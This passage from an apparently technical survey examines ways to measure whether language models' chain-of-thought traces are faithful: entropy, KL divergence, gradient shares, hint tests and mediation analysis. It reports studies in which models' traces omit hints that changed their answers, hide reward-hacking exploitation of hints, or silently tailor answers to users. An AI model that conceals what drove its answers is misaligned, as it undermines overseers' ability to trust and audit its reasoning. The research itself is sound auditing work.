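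*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a related distortion. When the researchers moved a model's activations along a straight line just before the output step, with no layers left to process the change, KL divergence still stayed nearly flat and then rose steeply, as if the model had crossed a threshold.

Near-certain answers are common after a trace. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found substantially lower entropy with step-by-step prompts than with standard prompts. The masked scores are therefore least reliable after a trace, which is when auditors are most likely to use them.

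Measuring the change in log-odds would remove the dependence on the starting point. With more than two answers, researchers often use a related measure, the logit difference, which is the gap between two candidate answers' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that changes in logit difference do not depend on the starting point the way changes in probability do. The choice of measure can alter a finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that, for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

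Log-odds also have a drawback, because a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.989 counts about as much as one from 0.60 to 0.12, although the first fall would hardly ever change what a user sees. KL is a reasonable measure of how much the output changed, but it is misleading about how much the model relied on a route.

Another option is to normalize the KL divergence. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, study hidden vectors that are meant to replace written reasoning. They divide the KL divergence from using the vectors by the divergence from leaving the reasoning out. This makes scores easier to compare across problems, but the ratio becomes unstable when leaving out the reasoning makes little difference, as it may when the model can answer from the prompt.

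### Entropy at individual tokens

Researchers also measure entropy at each token in the trace. Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about which token to write next, calculated over its whole vocabulary. It is easy to compute and varies sharply along a trace, but its peaks are not necessarily the places where the model is reasoning.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones tended to complete a word or a formula. They called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning could go in different directions from there.

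They also tested the idea by experiment. Making token choice less random at the forks lowered scores more than making it less random elsewhere. They then used reinforcement learning to update the model on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.04 points higher on AIME 2025 and 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on every token. Training on only the other four-fifths made performance markedly worse.

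These results are good evidence that variety at uncertain points helps models explore and learn. However, they are averages over many problems, so they do not show that a particular "wait" affected the answer that followed it. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the next token, but a token's importance depends on whether the alternatives would have led to different answers. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities and reach 9 with either. In "23 − 20 = 3", the model is almost certain to write the 3, yet changing it to 4 could change the answer.

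Papamichalis and Ruane show how token entropy combines different kinds of uncertainty. They divide the vocabulary into scaffolding, such as connectives and formatting, and content, which is everything else. If s is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, then

H = H_b(s) + s H_S + (1 − s) H_C

Here H_b(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffolding or content, H_S the uncertainty about which scaffolding token it would be, and H_C the uncertainty about which content token. Suppose scaffolding and content are equally likely, a scaffolding token is equally likely to be any of five connectives, and the content is nearly settled, with an H_C of 0.08 nats. The total is about 1.54 nats. Now suppose another position is in the middle of a calculation, with no chance of scaffolding and an H_C of 1.34 nats. Its total is also 1.34 nats, so ranking by total entropy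 would put the choice of connective above the unsettled calculation.

This also happens in real models. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on a reasoning model's outputs, scaffolding made up 26–41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. But in one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried information about the next content token, so a "wait" can sometimes steer what follows.

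Researchers still often use high-entropy tokens as markers of reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) treats the top 5% of tokens by entropy in each trace as markers of uncertainty and redirection, and again finds that they are mostly transition words. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds that many of these words, including "maybe" and "wait", come from positions where attention is concentrated on a small part of the context. Uncertainty about the next token therefore doesn't indicate that the model is combining information from many earlier steps.

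If high-entropy steps held the essential reasoning, keeping them should preserve the answer better than keeping steps at random. Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They kept only some sentences of each trace, gave the shortened trace back to the model with the prompt, and made it answer immediately. Keeping the sentences with the highest average entropy did worse than random selection for all six models, on both competition mathematics and logic puzzles, although several of the puzzle gaps were very small.

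When Candussio and colleagues selected individual tokens, low-entropy tokens had an advantage only in mathematics, and it disappeared when they excluded numbers. Digits tend to have low entropy because there are few to choose from, and they carry much of the content of a calculation.

They also kept only the number tokens and restored the hidden states those tokens had in the original run. On average, 9% of the trace was enough to recover 90% of the original accuracy on AIME 2025. Without the original states, the same numbers did not reach 90% at any length tested. Part of this gap is because a string of bare digits is hard for a model to read. But the result also suggests that a lot of information can remain available to the answer when a mask blocks only the answer's attention to the prompt.

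Entropy can also be a weak sign of whether an answer is correct. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) estimated how uncertain a model's prediction was at successive layers. Solutions in which this uncertainty lasted into deeper layers were more often correct, with accuracy rising from 17% in the lowest group to 41% in the highest. But the measure ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a strong association with correctness would not show whether the model used its trace.

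Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use entropy more narrowly, to help choose which tokens to test. They discard the lowest-entropy tokens, replace each remaining candidate with an alternative, and let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. They then measure how much the sentence and the model's later predictions change, because "uncertainty alone does not imply causal importance". Across four sets of questions, their detector's accuracy fell by 2 to 19 percentage points when they selected tokens by entropy alone, and by 3 to 10 points when they used only the replacement test, so entropy did help.

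## Gradient measures

Masking removes all of the answer's direct access to the prompt or the trace, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If raising an input by 0.001 raises a function's output by 0.005, the derivative is about 5, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. For a linear function such as 2x + 3y, the derivatives are 2 and 3 everywhere, so they also give the effect of large changes. A neural network is nonlinear, so its derivatives describe only its behavior near the current input.

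Developers compute gradients mainly to train models. The backpropagation algorithm starts from the model's error and works back through the layers, calculating how the error would change with each number in the network. Continuing the same calculation back to the input shows how sensitive the output is to each token.

### The prompt's share and the trace's share

Jia and colleagues start from the answer loss, L_A, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its answer when it can attend to both the prompt and the trace. Each token t has an embedding e_t, the vector that represents it at the bottom of the network. The token's score is

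g_t = ‖∂L_A / ∂e_t‖₂

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. g_t is therefore the fastest rate at which the loss can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. The two measures add up these scores over the prompt P or the trace C and divide by the total, which also includes the answer tokens A:

Grad-DE = Σ g_t over P / Σ g_t over P, C and A

Grad-Nec = Σ g_t over C / Σ g_t over P, C and A

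If the scores add up to 2 for the prompt, 5 for the trace and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 25% (2/8) and Grad-Nec is 62.5% (5/8). Jia and colleagues read a high Grad-DE as a sign that the model relied on a shortcut from the prompt, and a high Grad-Nec as a sign that the answer depended on the trace. The answer's own tokens are included in the total because early ones affect later ones, so a longer answer can lower both measures.

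Computing g_t for every token takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Deleting parts of a trace one at a time, as Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) do in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, takes a separate run for each part, so a trace of 200 sentences would need 200 runs for the trace alone. Jia and colleagues consider exact tests of necessity impractical during training and use g_t as an approximation. The main practical restriction is that backpropagation requires the model's weights, which users of most commercial services don't have.

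Jia and colleagues prefer gradients to KL divergence when answers are nearly certain, and some algebra shows why the gradient shares are more stable there. If the answer is a single token with probability p, then for any input

derivative of the loss = −(1 − p) × derivative of the log-odds

The factor 1 − p falls from 0.4 at p = 0.60 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, so every g_t shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The factor is the same for every g_t, so dividing each by the total cancels it.

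The factor does not cancel for longer answers, because each answer token has its own probability. Suppose the model answers "The cafeteria has 9 apples", with a probability of 0.6 for "The" and 0.999 for "9". The factors are 0.4 and 0.001, so "The" counts 400 times as much as "9" if their log-odds are equally sensitive. Grad-DE would then mostly reflect where the model got "The". An auditor who wants to know where the model got "9" should calculate the loss on that token alone.

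### Saturation

Certainty can also flatten the function inside the network, and dividing by the total does not correct for that. Suppose an answer's log-odds are

4 tanh(3c) + 0.5p

where c is the strength of the evidence in the trace and p the strength of the evidence in the prompt. Both are 1 when the text is present and 0 when it is absent. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off just below 1. At c = p = 1, the results are as follows.

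| | Trace | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the log-odds | 0.118 | 0.5 |
| Share of the gradient | 19% | 81% |
| Answer's probability after removing this source, from 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The gradient shows that this model relies mostly on the prompt, but removing each source in turn shows that it relies mostly on the trace. Both results are correct, but they describe changes of different sizes. The trace's evidence is so strong that weakening it slightly has little effect, although removing it would leave the model close to guessing.

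This is called saturation, and researchers knew of it long before they applied gradients to reasoning traces. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A small nonzero gradient can also be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at 1.

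Attention can saturate too. When nearly all of it is on one token, a small change to the vectors that set the attention weights has little effect on those weights. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates missed many important components for this reason. Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, greatly reduced the number of misses. This error is likely when an answer token attends almost entirely to the last line of a trace. The gradient can still reflect the information the model takes from that line, but it may miss what directed attention there.

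Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. It moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance moved. The resulting contributions add up to the total change in the output. In the example above, with a baseline of c = p = 0, the trace contributes 3.98 to the log-odds and the prompt 0.5, so the trace's share is 89%. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), integrated gradients was much less affected by saturation than the gradient multiplied by the input. The method typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. It also needs a baseline, and it is unclear what neutral baseline would suit a reasoning trace.

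### Redundancy

A gradient can also miss a source when another source is enough on its own. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other input keeps it at its maximum.

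A model could treat the apple problem in the same way if the teacher's remark and the trace both give 9 and either is enough for the model to answer 9. The gradient for each would then be small, and deleting them one at a time would not reveal their influence. An experimenter would have to remove both or make them disagree.

Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares, so they also don't show whether the underlying gradients are small. If the prompt's scores add up to 0.002 and the trace's to 0.001, the prompt's share is two-thirds, the same as with totals of 2 and 1. Reporting the totals as well would at least let an auditor see when the model is in a flat region.

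### Sign, length and scale

A norm is never negative, so g_t does not distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. "My teacher thinks it's 9" and "my teacher thinks it isn't 9" could have equally high scores in a run where the model answers 9. Opposing influences also add up instead of cancelling. A prompt with one sentence for the answer and another equally strong sentence against it may get a large share, even though removing both would change nothing.

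The sums depend on length. If a prompt has 100 tokens, a trace has 900, and every token has the same score, the prompt's share of the total is 10%. If the trace has 1,900 tokens at the same score per token, the prompt's share falls to 5%. This matters when comparing a model before and after training, because reinforcement learning often changes the length of traces. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens would remove the effect of length, but it would also dilute the score of a single decisive hint in a long prompt.

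The size of a derivative also depends on the units of the input. In the tanh example, suppose we measure the trace's evidence on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The model's behaviour stays the same, but the derivative for the trace is ten times smaller and the prompt's share rises from 81% to 98%. Embeddings have no natural unit. If two tokens matter equally but one has a much longer embedding, a change of fixed size is proportionally smaller for the longer one. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for units but not for saturation.

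### A nudge is not an edit

The small change behind a gradient does not correspond to any actual text. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so moving slightly away from the embedding of "3" does not reach the embedding of another token. Replacing "3" with "4" is a jump in one particular direction, while g_t describes the most sensitive direction, which may be different. A token can therefore have a high score even if no realistic replacement would change the answer, or a low score even if one would.

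One can instead estimate the effect of a specific replacement by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the old and new vectors. When interpretability researchers do this with activations inside a model, they call it attribution patching, and they use it to avoid running activation patching on every component. Comparing the estimates with the real effects of patching shows how well a gradient predicts a finite change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large.

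In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made the same comparison for 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. In one task, an attention head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th by gradient because the estimate was less than a quarter of the true value. The error came mainly from how later layers responded to the change, so examining only the patched component would not have revealed it.

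Their correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes, cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. These experiments changed a single token or name. A gradient estimate is likely to be less accurate for a larger change, such as replacing a whole step of a trace.

### What Grad-DE includes

Despite its name, Grad-DE measures more than the prompt's direct effect. A small change to a prompt token can affect the answer through direct attention or by changing the hidden states at trace positions that the answer then attends to, and the gradient combines both effects. It excludes the prompt's influence on which words the model wrote, because the written trace stays fixed during the calculation.

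This is partly an advantage for an auditor who sees only the words, because both routes bypass the written trace and KL-DE can miss the one through the hidden states. However, Grad-DE also counts the prompt's normal contribution to the reasoning. When the model processes "3 + 6 =" in the apple trace, it may check the 6 against the question, and the gradient attributes some of that work to the prompt. Jia and colleagues' training method blocks the backward signal along the connections from answer to prompt. Comparing gradients with and without such a block could separate the direct part, but Grad-DE does not make this comparison.

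Grad-Nec does not show that the model used the meaning of the trace. If a model computes over a row of dots, slightly changing a dot's embedding can disturb the computation at that position. The dots may therefore receive a large share of the gradient even though they mean nothing to a reader.

### Earlier tests of saliency maps

Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are based on saliency maps, which researchers first used to explain image classifiers. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues proposed displaying the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to each pixel as a picture. Many variants followed, and people often judged them by whether they highlighted the object in the image.

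In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues showed why this was a poor standard. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal. But according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, looked much the same even after the whole model had been randomized.

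A further check used networks trained on random labels. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. The maps that failed were plausible but unfaithful, because they showed the structure of the image rather than what the network had learned.

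A useful minimum check for Grad-DE would be to recalculate it with random model weights. If the prompt's share hardly changed, that share would mostly reflect the length of the text or the model's architecture. Passing the check would not be enough to show that the measure is valid.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a stricter test, using text classifiers that they knew relied on particular tokens. They added artificial tokens to some of the training examples, and these tokens determined the correct label. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on new texts containing the tokens, while models trained without the tokens scored 50%, so the high scores had to come from the tokens. They then ranked all the tokens in each text by gradient and checked whether the artificial ones came first.

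The results depended heavily on the model. With BERT, a transformer like today's language models but much smaller, the norm of the gradient put 87–100% of the planted tokens at the top. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, the figure was around 50% on six of the nine datasets. In most of those six, the label depended on two tokens, and the gradient norm often ranked one at the top and the other far down.

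Simple norms also did better on BERT than methods designed to correct their faults. Averaging the gradient's components, which preserves their signs, found only 34–46% of the planted tokens. Integrated gradients handle saturation correctly in theory, but they did worse than the norm in every configuration tested. Their success on one dataset ranged from 29% to 81%, depending on settings such as the baseline.

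This is encouraging for Grad-DE, which uses the same norm on transformers. But the lowest BERT score came from the dataset with the longest texts, about 200 words each, and reasoning traces can be thousands of words long. Finding one decisive token is also easier than measuring how much a model relied on the prompt as a whole.

### The correlation between entropy and gradients

*Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a relationship between entropy and gradients as a "fingerprint" of reasoning models. The study compared three 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family: a base model, a version fine-tuned on safety data, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each token, it measured the entropy of the model's prediction and the size of the gradient with respect to the weights in the model's attention layers. This differs from g_t, which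 uses the gradient with respect to the input embeddings.

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities rank the tokens in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. On mathematical reasoning texts, it was −0.649 for the reasoning model, −0.171 for the base model and +0.148 for the safety-tuned model. So in the reasoning model, tokens with more uncertain predictions tended to have smaller gradients.

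The correlation also changed during training. Fine-tuning the base model on reasoning traces took it from −0.171 to −0.494, and reinforcement learning then took it to −0.556. Reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning took it only to −0.318. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, so the pattern is not specific to one family of models.

There is less evidence that the correlation helps a model reason. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math using reinforcement learning with an added reward for a more negative correlation. The model averaged 69.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for the same algorithm without the reward. However, the run with the reward used a learning rate three times as high. At the lower rate, models trained with the reward averaged 66.2–66.6%. The reward did not change Qwen3-4B's average, and Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse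 with it.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues argue that a confident prediction requires a large hidden state in the last layer, and that a large hidden state produces a large gradient. This should apply to any language model, yet the correlation was weak in the base model and positive in the safety-tuned one. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that larger hidden states went with more uncertain predictions in four models, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.67. They measured the last quarter of the layers and used a different norm, so their findings do not directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, but they do make the explanation less convincing.

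Even if the correlation reliably identifies reasoning models, an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular answer came from its trace. The correlation is a pattern across many tokens, and each gradient concerns the prediction of one token, not the final answer. A reasoning model that took its 9 from the teacher's remark and then wrote out the apple sum could show the same correlation as one that got 9 by doing the sum.

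### What entropy and gradients add to each other

Entropy and gradients are more useful together when both concern the answer. The answer entropy H_q(A | C) measures how uncertain another model is about the answer given the words of the trace. Grad-Nec measures how sensitive the audited model is to small changes in the trace. A row of dots may have a high Grad-Nec but leave the answer entropy high, while a well-written rationalisation may have a low answer entropy and a low Grad-Nec.

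An auditor has reason to investigate when the two measures disagree, although a low Grad-Nec may also be due to saturation or redundancy. If they agree, the trace is a better candidate for being faithful than either measure alone would suggest. Jia and colleagues found that both measures ranked the faithfulness of two models in the same order as outside judges did.

But agreement does not establish what caused the answer. If a model rationalises the teacher's 9 and then copies its answer from the last line of the trace, the entropy is low and Grad-Nec may be high. Both measures take the written trace as given, so neither can detect that the remark led the model to write it. Testing that would require changing the remark and letting the model write a new trace.

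## Tests that change the prompt

In the hint test, the experimenter asks the model a question, usually multiple-choice, then asks it again with a hint towards another option. They keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option, and check whether the new trace mentions the hint. Suppose a model answers 9 to the apple question, but 8 once the prompt includes "my teacher thinks it's 8". If the new trace doesn't mention the teacher, most studies count it as unfaithful.

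Adding the hint is an intervention, so if the model gives the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, the hint influenced the model. Checking the trace only involves reading it, and doesn't show how the hint affected the answer.

A single switch is weaker evidence, because models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model changes its answer 10% of the time on four-option questions and picks evenly among the other three options. It would land on the hinted option by chance on 3.3% of questions. If the experimenter sees switches to the hinted option on 20% of questions, about a sixth of them happened by chance, and a trace that leaves out the hint is accurate in those cases. With only two options, every change of answer looks like following the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using wrong hints on questions that the model answers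 correctly without them. It also uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### How often traces mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whatever was in that position, and their traces never mentioned the ordering. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers.

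Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the same paper found that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete. Young also reports its finding that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

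Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from general-knowledge and graduate-level science exams. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorisation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

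Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the claim about an earlier conversation in 35.5% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and the unauthorised answer in 79.4%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The omission of a helpful hint is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out the same answer without it.

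DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the two studies used different criteria for acknowledgement. The gap is a good reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the model.

An auditor who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who reads the trace. Young's keyword search found words associated with the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

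Models that act as agents also receive information from tools, such as a search of the user's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers gave the models cues that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the trace included a decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, the trace included this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical text came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The decision also appeared less often when the models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history.

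Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows a cue without recording the decision:

share followed silently = share followed × (1 − share of those recorded)

If a model follows half of all cues and records the decision in 40% of those cases, it follows 30% of all cues without recording the decision. Because this share depends on both rates, a model that records few such decisions may still rarely follow cues, and one that records most of them may leave many unrecorded if it follows cues often.

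Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, compared simple hints, which stated an answer, with hints that required a calculation to find it. They tested 11 models from six families, extending an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Gemini models. They measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged across the 11 models from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint generally did the calculation in the trace.

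This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long calculations have to pass through the text. But as Dhoot and Hao acknowledge, the models may have ignored some of the harder hints because they couldn't decode them. In a further experiment, Dhoot and Hao found many tasks where a model could decode the hint without a reasoning trace but still usually wrote out the steps. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%.

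### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A trace can mention a hint without presenting it as the reason for the answer. For example, it might include the professor's opinion but give other reasons for choosing the option the professor suggested. Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on the classifier, the procedure that labels the traces.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search labelled 74.4% as faithful. When a panel of three language models also judged the traces that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, labelled 69.7% as faithful.

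The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion, where the search and panel together gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The search and panel counted 883 traces as faithful that Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened for only two. The classifiers also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first according to the search and panel but seventh according to Sonnet.

Sonnet's stricter question still covers only the reasons given in the trace. A trace may give the professor's opinion as the deciding reason even though the model would have chosen that option without it.

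### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues (July 2025) argue that a trace by itself is not an explanation. They cite hint tests and two other kinds of evidence. In the first, a model makes an error in its trace and later corrects it without comment. For example, a model works out a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. In the second, a model makes a nonsensical leap in a hard competition problem and still reaches the correct answer. In both cases, following the written steps literally would not produce the model's answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside them.

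A careful reader could notice the change from 16 to 13, but may have no way to notice that the written steps omit a hint. Hint tests are therefore more worrying for an auditor, even though the other cases show a clearer mismatch between the steps and the answer.

Barez and colleagues conclude that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They still value traces for communication, but want researchers to verify them with causal methods such as activation patching. They are partly concerned with how people already use traces, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret models, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

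Zaman and Srivastava replied in a December 2025 paper, later published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They agree that hints change answers and that traces often leave them out, but they dispute that leaving out a hint shows a trace is unfaithful.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. The questions came from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, two sets of science questions, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination, at least 80% of the traces that led to a switched answer contained no acknowledgment of the hint. With the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all of these traces lacked one.

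Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the traces labelled unfaithful. One replaces the trace with an ellipsis, and the other trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps. In both, a trace counts as faithful if the answer changes. The table shows the results on the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions for the professor's opinion.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
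| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 1,427 | 161 | 345 |
| Traces labelled unfaithful by the hint test | 1,181 (83%) | 158 (98%) | 318 (92%) |
| Of these, faithful by the ellipsis test | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 44 of 78 (56%) |
| Of these, faithful by the forgetting test | 239 of 711 (34%) | 54 of 83 (65%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Some totals are smaller because the forgetting test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. Many of Llama 3 8B's traces were also empty or degenerate, so its percentages describe a small and unusual subset.

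Pass rates were much lower in other settings. On StrategyQA with the professor's opinion, none of Gemma's 83 traces passed either test. On OpenbookQA with the metadata hint, one of 471 traces from the larger Llama 3.3 70B passed the ellipsis test.

These tests check whether the answer depends on the trace or on the knowledge in its steps, whereas the hint test checks whether the trace mentions a known influence. Either can be true without the other. For example, a model may copy its answer from the last line of a rationalisation that omits the influence. The results are evidence that many of these traces mattered, but not that leaving out the hint was harmless.

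### Sampling more traces

Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that a model may be able to report the hint but not do so every time. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k such responses has a trace that acknowledges the hint. If n responses switched and c of them acknowledged it, then

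faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, faithful@k reached about 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the metadata and the black squares, it barely rose on average for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise in faithful@k as a sign that many traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that the curves for different hints would have similar shapes if faithful traces were occasional accidents.

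But faithful@k rises with k for any model that sometimes acknowledges a hint. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of acknowledging it, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 traces is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. If each trace has a 0.2% chance, the result is 3%, which would look nearly flat on a graph. Different base rates could therefore explain both kinds of curve. A high value shows that the model can write about the hint, but an auditor usually has one trace, and in the first example that trace would omit the hint 87% of the time.

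The automatic judge adds to the uncertainty. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to decide whether traces acknowledged the hint, and compared its decisions with their own labels on 100 cases. The judge agreed with their labels in 80% of cases, but 36% of the traces it flagged acknowledged the hint (precision), and it found 31% of the traces that did (recall).

These figures imply that 16 of the 100 traces acknowledged the hint. The judge found five of them, missed 11 and wrongly flagged nine others. A judge that never flagged an acknowledgment would have agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. The overall rate of unacknowledged hints may still be about right, even though many individual labels are wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

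The errors matter more for faithful@k, since one wrongly flagged trace makes a whole set of k count as a success. Nine false alarms among 84 traces is a rate of 11%. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, faithful@16 would be 0.84 for a model that never acknowledged the hint. The flat curves show that false alarms were rarer than that for the metadata and the black squares, but they could account for some of the rise with the professor's opinion.

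Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the judge's weakness. They repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests using only traces with no hint-related words, and the overall trends remained. A GPT-4o judge made only one false alarm on the same 100 cases but missed 12 acknowledgements.

### Direct and indirect effects

None of these results shows how much of the hint's influence passed through the trace. Causal mediation analysis addresses that question by splitting the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

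Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used this method with the trace as the mediator. They changed the question, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to the same question about Neptune, and got a trace for each version. The direct effect was the drop in accuracy when they paired the new question with the old trace, and the indirect effect was the drop when they paired the old question with the new trace.

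On grade-school word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0, so the stronger model relied relatively more on the question. Paul and colleagues also found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given an altered trace, which they treat as a sign of unfaithfulness. The low rate may partly reflect good error detection, since a model should ignore a trace about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan.

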